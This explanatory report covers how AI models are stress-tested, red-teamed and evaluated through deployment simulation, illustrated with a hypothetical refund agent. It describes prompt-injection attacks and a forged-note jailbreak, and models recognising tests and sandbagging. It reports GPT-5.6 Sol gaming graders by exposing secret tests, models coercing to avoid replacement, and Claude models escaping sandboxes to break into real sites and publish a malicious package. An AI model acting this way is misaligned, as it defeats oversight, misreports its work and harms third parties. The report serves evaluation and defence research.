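# Stress Testing and Realistic Simulation in AI Safety Evaluation: What They Cost and Why Companies Skip Them

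## What are stress tests and deployment simulations?

Stress tests and deployment simulations are two ways to examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system before its release. In a stress test, testers use hard, hostile or unusual conditions to find out how badly the system can fail. In a deployment simulation, they imitate real use to estimate how the system will behave after release. Both go beyond the ordinary benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that testers run and score the same way for every model.

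Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they are weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. One of its examples is a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

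### A refund agent and the terms for testing it

Suppose an online shop wants an AI system to answer its customers and pay their refunds. The shop rents a model from an AI company, which makes the shop a deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on a model, usually someone else's. The shop's engineers then write a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. This scaffold contains the refund policy and connects the model to the order database and the payment system. The model can then work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps. To refund a broken kettle, for example, it looks up the order, checks the date, asks for a photograph and pays the customer.

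A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one test case. During a run, the model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in a run. It largely sets the price of the run, because AI companies usually charge by the token. A person or another model, called the grader, then reads the record and decides whether the run contains a failure, such as a refund that the policy forbids. The failure rate is the share of runs with a given failure. Graders make mistakes, and a careless grader can distort the failure rate as much as a change in the agent would.

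The engineers may want to know what the agent can do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities). For example, they might test whether it can work out the refund on a half-returned order paid for with a voucher, which is a capability, or whether it tends to pay customers who have no claim but keep insisting, which is a propensity. To test a capability, testers give the model as much help as they can, and a few clean successes are strong evidence that the capability exists. To measure a propensity, they need many runs under natural conditions to see how often the agent does something when nobody is steering it. Bengio and colleagues judge current methods unreliable for both.

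### Where a benchmark falls short

The shop's engineers start with a benchmark: 300 written requests, each with its correct outcome. The agent gets 96% of them right, which shows the engineers that it can read the policy and do the sums. They can later use the same requests to test a cheaper model. But they also need to know how many bad refunds to expect after launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company OpenAI, gives three reasons why ordinary tests are a poor guide to that: they cover too few situations, their cases are unlike real use, and models sometimes recognise them as tests.

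Coverage depends on what the test writers thought of. None of the 300 requests comes from a customer who claims to be the shop's manager, because nobody thought of it. Models can fail on much smaller surprises. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Tests can also miss failures that develop over long conversations. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, cite work on attackers who spread a harmful goal over many innocent-looking messages, so that a system passes every single-message test and still fails. Large developers' tests have gaps too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff with limited internal access to a model for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release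 tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring access to a limited group.

The cases are also unrepresentative of real requests. Engineers write them to be clear and easy to grade, or choose them because earlier models got them wrong. Real customers attach the wrong receipt, complain about two parcels at once and change their minds halfway. A 4% error rate on the benchmark therefore does not mean a 4% error rate in the shop, and the engineers cannot tell whether the real rate is higher or lower.

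The remaining weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of ordinary test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The shop's benchmark would be about as easy to recognise, because every customer in it is Jane Doe with order number 12345. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal signals were consistent with test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

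Newer models are better at telling the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on this kind of sorting, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest release scored highest in each of the three commercial model families.

Recognition distorts a result only if the model then behaves differently, and the direction is hard to predict. As Li and colleagues explain, a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On a capability test it may hold back on purpose, a behaviour that researchers call sandbagging. The measurements are just as mixed:

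- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The preceding version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The author had spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.
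- In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and across the study suspicion did not appear to sway outcomes systematically.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models in their OpenAI study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted its success rate substantially, one way if the stated purpose was right and the other way if it was wrong.

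This evidence suggests that a model doesn't always look better when it knows it is being tested, so testers can't treat every score as a best case. It is safer to build tests that a model has little reason to recognize as tests.

### How badly, and how often

The shop now hires three people to spend a week trying to cheat the agent. This is red teaming, a stress test in which people or programs attack a system by searching for inputs that make it fail. The three attackers complete 200 runs, and in 30 of them (15%) the agent pays a refund it should have refused. In the worst case, an attacker pastes a forged note from "the payments department" into the chat, and the agent refunds a €900 television twice. No request in the benchmark could have revealed this failure. Bengio and colleagues consider the main advantage of a red team over a benchmark to be that the team can change its approach as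 it learns how a particular system reacts. Stress tests can also be run without an attacker. For example, an engineer might make the order database crash in the middle of a payment.

The 15% comes from 200 conversations with people who were trying to steal, so it does not predict the rate in the shop. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly note that a well-known set of simulated stress tests, in which leading models under pressure used coercion or concealment to avoid being replaced, does not establish how common such behaviour is in deployed systems. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, because teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws, and because the results depend on who is in the team, how many rounds of attack it gets and which tools the model has.

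Stress tests are also easy for models to recognise, perhaps because they are so contrived. Williams and colleagues looked at tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its instructions, and for reward hacking, in which it exploits loopholes in the scoring. Depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

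The shop needs a deployment simulation to estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. Its engineers draw 5,000 conversations at random from last month's customer-service log and have the agent answer them. A mock payment system returns fake confirmations, so no money moves. (OpenAI's version, a replay simulation, has a new model write the next reply in logged conversations.) The agent pays a wrong refund in 40 runs, or 0.8%, nearly always because the customer mentions two orders in one message and the agent refunds the wrong one. At 50,000 conversations a month, that comes to about 400 wrong refunds. The red team didn't find this fault because it was looking for ones a thief would exploit.

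*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its AI customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes, with synthetic responses replacing the tools that would read or change live records. The simulations exposed failed tool calls and a faulty technical configuration. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. The bank still relies on live evaluation with customers for its deployment decisions.

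A little arithmetic shows why the shop needs both tests. Its overall failure rate is a sum over all the situations the agent will meet:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of conversations in a situation × failure rate in that situation)

A stress test measures the second factor, the failure rate, in a few nasty situations, but not the first, how often those situations occur. A simulation estimates the whole sum, but common situations dominate it. Suppose 10 of the shop's 50,000 monthly customers try the forged note, and it works 15% of the time. A sample of 5,000 conversations will contain about one attempt, and most likely no successful one. As long as few people know the trick, it costs the shop one or two refunds a month. If somebody posts it online and 5,000 people try it, the shop will give about 750 refunds, an increase the engineers could not have predicted from last month's log.

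Williams and colleagues, who developed the OpenAI method, accept this limit. A simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Developers also cannot use old conversations to see what happens when a system gains new abilities. If the shop later lets its agent change delivery addresses, few logged conversations will test that ability. The researchers recommend using other methods alongside simulation for such rare or new dangers.

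Stress tests and deployment simulations differ in how the testers choose their cases. A red team picks the cases most likely to go wrong, whereas a simulation needs a fair sample of what customers actually do. Realism doesn't separate the two, since a red team can also work in a very lifelike copy of the shop.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves, especially frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, deployment simulation, and stress testing by adversarial auditing as separate parts of the company's programme, each with its own limits. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, also test its models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four of them, Apollo Research,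 METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

Some third-party evaluators are government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to a UK government factsheet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 of these systems. Deployers such as Nubank or the invented shop come last in the chain. Only they know their own scaffold, policy and customers, so a developer's tests of the bare model cannot replace theirs.

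All of these testers need money, time and data. Money pays for tokens, graders and skilled attackers. Time is short because there is usually a release date to meet, and Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Realistic simulation mostly needs production data, the records of how people use a released system. A new company has none, and an established one seldom shares its own. Companies may shorten or skip these tests because they lack these resources, or because they have them and prefer to use them for something else. A law or a cheaper test that solves one of these problems may not solve the other.

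## How is a stress test carried out?

Testers begin a stress test by choosing a harm. They build a situation in which it could happen and decide which safeguards to leave in place. Then they put the system under pressure, repeat the attempt, grade the records and work out what the failures mean. The repeated runs take computing power. Most of the other steps take the time of people who know the harm, the software or the model well.

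### Choosing a harm and building a situation

"The agent might be careless with money" is too vague to test. The refund shop's engineers have to turn it into an event that a grader can recognise in the record of a run, such as a refund to somebody who never bought anything. A colleague who handles fraud can help them. Testing for more dangerous harms requires rarer expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company had a panel of experts try their own biology scenarios on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and judge how close the models' advice would bring a motivated novice to competent work.

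Somebody then has to write the scenarios. In spring 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute held a public contest to attack AI agents. The organisers first wrote 44 scenarios by hand, according to their paper *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Each scenario had an agent with a job to do, a set of simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success. Depending on the scenario, the attacker tried to extract private information or to make the agent adopt a goal that its rules excluded, produce prohibited content or carry out a prohibited action. Because the tools were simulated, successful attacks leaked no real medical records and spent no real money.

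Good situations also become too easy as models improve. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model can do without first developing more hard tasks. Some hard tasks require materials that are difficult to get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that to do this responsibly he would have to buy knowledge of such flaws on a market where governments bid against him.

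### Taking safeguards away

Developers usually train a released model to refuse harmful requests, and they may add separate filters that block requests or replies. If the system refuses a request in a test, the tester can't tell whether the model is incapable of the harmful task, was trained to refuse it, or was blocked by a filter. Testers who want to see the model's underlying behaviour therefore use a version with some or all of these protections removed.

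Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos to find out what the model can do, and Fable to find out what an ordinary user would encounter. It also gave outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. OpenAI made similar arrangements for GPT-5 with its testers in cybersecurity and biology. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because some sandbagging and scheming may be visible only there.

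These special versions have to be trained and hosted securely, and outsiders can get them only if the developer agrees. Testers have to go further with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because an attacker could retrain it to remove the safeguards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them in areas such as biology and hacking. It asked outside assessors to review its method and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure.

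A model's failure rate when tested alone can differ from that of the product built on it. Suppose the refund shop's payment system holds any refund above €200 until an employee approves it. The attacker with the forged note might still persuade the agent to refund the €900 television, but the system would hold the payment. The engineers need to test the agent both with and without the limit, because testing only with it won't show them what happens if somebody raises the limit.

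### People as attackers

The Gray Swan contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, tested models on a scale that an in-house team would struggle to match. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models from eight developers, including some models that were not yet public. New scenarios were added every week. Participants competed for cash prizes and did not know which model they were attacking. They saw at once whether an attempt had worked, so they could adjust and try again. They could attack in the chat itself or by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email.

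More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a customer's attachment, worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly by the user. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%.

The overall success rate depends on what is counted. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. The paper's own success rate, which divides successes by user sessions, averages 12.7%. Counted by behaviour, the rate is 100%, because participants repeatedly got every model to perform every targeted behaviour. The behaviour rate matters most to a company facing patient attackers, while the session rate is more useful for comparing models. However, OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants had presumably learned what works, so its session rate may be inflated.

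The number of attempts matters just as much. The organisers picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours after one attempt at each, and most models came close to 100% after ten. These attacks had already succeeded, so the figures apply to a well-prepared attacker.

Many of the attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. One text, which an attacker can reuse by swapping in a different harmful request, succeeded on 58% of all behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Finding attacks takes a great deal of human labour, but a tester can rerun them on the next model with little effort. The collection loses its value once developers train against it, and the organisers plan a private leaderboard and regular updates from new contests.

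Such contests have since become routine. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its contest on indirect prompt injection six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with British and American government institutes and several large developers as partners. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one such competition, in which 464 participants held 271,588 chats with 13 models and made 8,648 successful attacks. The organisers hid the models' names and in effect picked each participant's starting model at random, so that attackers would not all choose the one with the worst reputation. They also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models because some have none. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made the test less like the way many people use these models.

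### Models as attackers: Petri

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI models to do most of the work that a contest needs hundreds of volunteers for. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario and the behaviour to look for. An auditor model then simulates the user and the tools in a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception of the user or cooperation with misuse. According to Anthropic, a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour this way with only minutes of hands-on effort.

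A seed for the refund shop might describe a friendly customer who says an employee has already approved the refund by phone, and include an instruction to find out whether the agent will pretend to have checked. The auditor invents the customer's name, the order and the database's replies as it goes along.

The minutes of effort don't include writing a good library of seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its researchers write theirs. They spend most of their time thinking up possible behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. They draft rough seeds and discard those that are redundant or unclear about what they measure. They try the rest on a few models, sometimes including an older one that misbehaves more readily, to check that the scenarios can bring out the behaviour. Then they read the transcripts and rewrite the seeds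 wherever the auditor did something odd.

The January 2026 version had 181 seeds, 70 of them new. Anthropic ran each seed twice on each model, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judge models from three companies scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. At that rate, comparing ten models takes 3,620 long conversations and 10,860 readings, and few teams could find enough people to do that much reading. But two runs per seed are too few to show how often a model fails on it. The scores are also mainly useful for comparing models, because the average depends on how many seeds invite a given kind of misbehaviour, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary.

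The main difficulty is keeping the model under test from noticing the test. Some clues are unavoidable, because a test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it some authority. Others are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly or an obviously planted temptation. To reduce the avoidable clues, Anthropic's researchers rewrote seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation. They also added a classifier, a model that checks every message from the auditor and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks unrealistic. On Claude models, the median relative reduction in the rate of voiced suspicion was 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

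In the more realistic version, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models had missed the temptation because it was now so inconspicuous, which the researchers considered a likelier explanation than better behavior. Making a situation more natural also makes it less of a stress test, and testers won't notice this unless somebody reads the transcripts.

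Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). In May 2026 it passed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the model under test separately, and adds a component called Dish to make the tests more realistic.

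### Grading and interpreting the runs

The Gray Swan contest drew 1.8 million attempts, too many for people to grade them all, so AI judges gave the first verdict. Participants who disagreed could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. This reserved scarce human time for disputed verdicts, but an attack that the AI judge wrongly counted as a success could go uncorrected, because the attacker had no reason to appeal. The organisers used a stricter AI judge when they picked the 4,700 attacks for reuse.

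Even a correctly graded test may be inconclusive. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards removed, run a simulated campaign to influence people's opinions. The model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Testing with human targets would provide better evidence, but it would mean manipulating them.

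### When the model exploits the test

A model under pressure to succeed may get the score without doing the task. METR saw this when it set out to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's standard scaffold, the model had a higher detected rate of cheating than any earlier public model. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

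The result depends almost entirely on what the grader does with such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

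The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR excluded the runs with cheating, which left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the general trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

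Testers have to keep the answers and the scoring code where the agent can't reach them, and they have to search the records for cheating before they trust a score. Any cheating they miss is counted as a success, and more runs would not correct that error. The people searching need to understand both the task and the software around it, and they can search better with the model's unedited reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR. METR also suspects that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so testers may have to rewrite a task and run it again.

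METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a test before release cannot determine whether such a model misbehaves less or hides it better without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

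### When the test does damage

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Axios, the models did this autonomously during safety testing.

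The news led Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and it found three cases in which Claude had got into the real systems of other organisations. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Testers usually want a model to believe that a simulation is real, but these instructions led Claude to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case the invented company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the invented target, it found the real site and broke into it. In another case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install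 Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a further set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed these and found no other case as serious. Checking the network connection before the first run would have taken far less work than this search.

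The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

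The accidents require different precautions. Testers can catch a misconfigured connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before they let the model in. If the task needs the internet, they can restrict the model to a few addresses and have someone monitor the run who can stop it. The OpenAI case is harder to prevent because testers can't check for an unknown flaw. They need a second barrier behind the first, and monitoring that the model can't switch off. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

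In the British test and in all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Removing the safeguards lets testers see what a model can do, but it also takes away a layer that might have stopped the model, so the test environment has to be stronger than the one around the finished product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic has since changed its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of what the incidents had revealed.

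Testers can study the same behaviour more safely by deliberately weakening a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a program away from everything outside it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package.

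The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, and it concerns the same fault that had caused damage. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reports how often the model recognises a test but hardly estimates how much this changes its behaviour. Opus 5.5 did about as well in the sandbox and showed less awareness in Anthropic's audits, which is some reason to think the improvement is real. A stronger check would be to rerun the same scenarios without the clues that they are tests, or with the model's internal sense of being tested suppressed, and see whether the rate stays at 3.1%.

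## How is a deployment simulated before release, and how good are the predictions?

A tester can avoid many of the clues that reveal a test by using situations real people have already created. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this with old ChatGPT conversations. It forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, and can compare that forecast with the real rate after release.

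### The replay method

Williams and colleagues divide replay simulation into five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the real product.
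3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the grader's instructions for each kind. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader reads a sample of real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

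The same grader reads both sets, so the method predicts what the grader will flag, which may differ from what the model does. If the grader misses half of all hateful replies, it will miss about half in each set, and the forecast can look excellent even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

The simulation stops after one reply because continuing would require inventing the user's next message. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Still, the new model always enters a conversation that the old one has led so far. If the refund shop's new agent asks clearer questions than the old one, a replay doesn't capture the clearer answers it would have received.

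The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. The researchers excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and every conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

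### One category, from forecast to result

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or an unhealthy influence on the user. One of these is hate, meaning abusive, demeaning or violent content aimed at groups such as ethnic or religious minorities. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

In real conversations with GPT-5.2, the grader found hate in 17.8 of every 100,000 replies. To forecast the rate for GPT-5.4, the researchers had it answer prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and the grader found hate in 25.1 of every 100,000 replies. They expected hate to become more common because the old model's simulated rate was only 14.3. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, the rate had risen to 39.0.

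The researchers measure the size of a miss as a ratio, dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

error = 39.0 / 25.1 ≈ 1.6

A perfect forecast would score 1. In a million replies, the company would have expected about 251 hateful ones and got about 390.

Two simpler forecasts are useful for comparison. The first assumes that nothing changes from GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 17.8 per 100,000, and misses by a factor of 2.2. The second uses "challenging prompts", which are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts when it releases a model. GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1% of the hate prompts and GPT-5.4 on 5.7%, which correctly points to an increase. To convert failure rates on these hand-picked prompts into rates in ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line (on logarithmic scales) to the test results and real rates of the three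 earlier models. It gave 18.6 per 100,000, a miss by a factor of 2.1. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this comparison is better evidence of the direction of change than of exact rates.

### How good the forecasts were

For harmful content, the researchers could compare the simulation with the challenging prompts in 27 cases, covering nine categories in each of three releases. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation was wrong about disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

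The gap is large, but the sample is small. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses came from a single category, extremism, in which no model failed on any of the prompts, so they couldn't predict the direction of change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times.

OpenAI puts the median error of the rate forecasts at a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That figure is less impressive than it looks because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts the common ones above the rare ones will correlate strongly with the real rates. In the published data for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with the real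 rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that assume nothing changes.

The assumption of no change turned out to be hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule measured how improbable each forecast made the actual count, which gives common failures more weight. Five categories show how much the results varied (rates per 100,000 replies):

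| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was best at predicting lying about tools, in which a model misstates or invents what a tool returned. The rate tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, and GPT-5.2's old rate would have been a much better guess. These two categories and fabricated facts account for nearly the whole difference in the average score. Without calculator hacking,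 the simulation would have been only slightly behind.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation does better on larger changes, which matter most. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Before release, however, a developer doesn't know which rates will change and has only the forecast to go by. Of the five largest changes that the simulation predicted from GPT-5.2's real rates, it got the direction right for three. It predicted that the other two rates, for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, would fall, but they rose. Developers therefore have good reason to investigate an alarming forecast before release and to be somewhat suspicious of a reassuring one.

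The history of the forecasts also weakens the comparison. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, so that nobody could change them later. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat the challenging prompts in eight of nine categories. The researchers then found that they had made an error in converting the challenging prompts into rates and had mistyped a figure for fabricated facts. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation, and after the corrections it beat the challenging prompts in only six categories. The result is still statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer call it confirmatory, because they corrected the conversion after seeing the outcomes.

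Only the March forecasts show what OpenAI could have known on release day. They did better than the challenging prompts in seven of nine categories (p = 0.13), but on average they were no better than assuming no change. The evidence that replay can warn of large changes is encouraging, but most of it comes from reconstructions of past releases and a simulator that the team improved after the fact.

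The evidence that the audit can find unknown failures is similarly limited. It consists of one success with one fairly common behaviour, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. That behaviour, calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only important new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases. The researchers found afterwards that their auditor would have caught it in a simulation. For GPT-5.4, the auditor found nothing new in real conversations after the release.

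### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because the imitation environment differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently than they did to the old one. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers used real conversations with the model to separate these two sources of error.

The researchers first had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations, so any difference from its real rate had to come from the environment. They then compared those simulated replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had written to GPT-5.2's prefixes. The model and the environment were the same for both sets, so the difference between them came from the conversations. The two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

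Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect imitation of it, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since changed. If they are right, engineers can fix the worst errors, which would be harder if the cause were unpredictable users. Replaying more conversations would not correct errors caused by a poor imitation.

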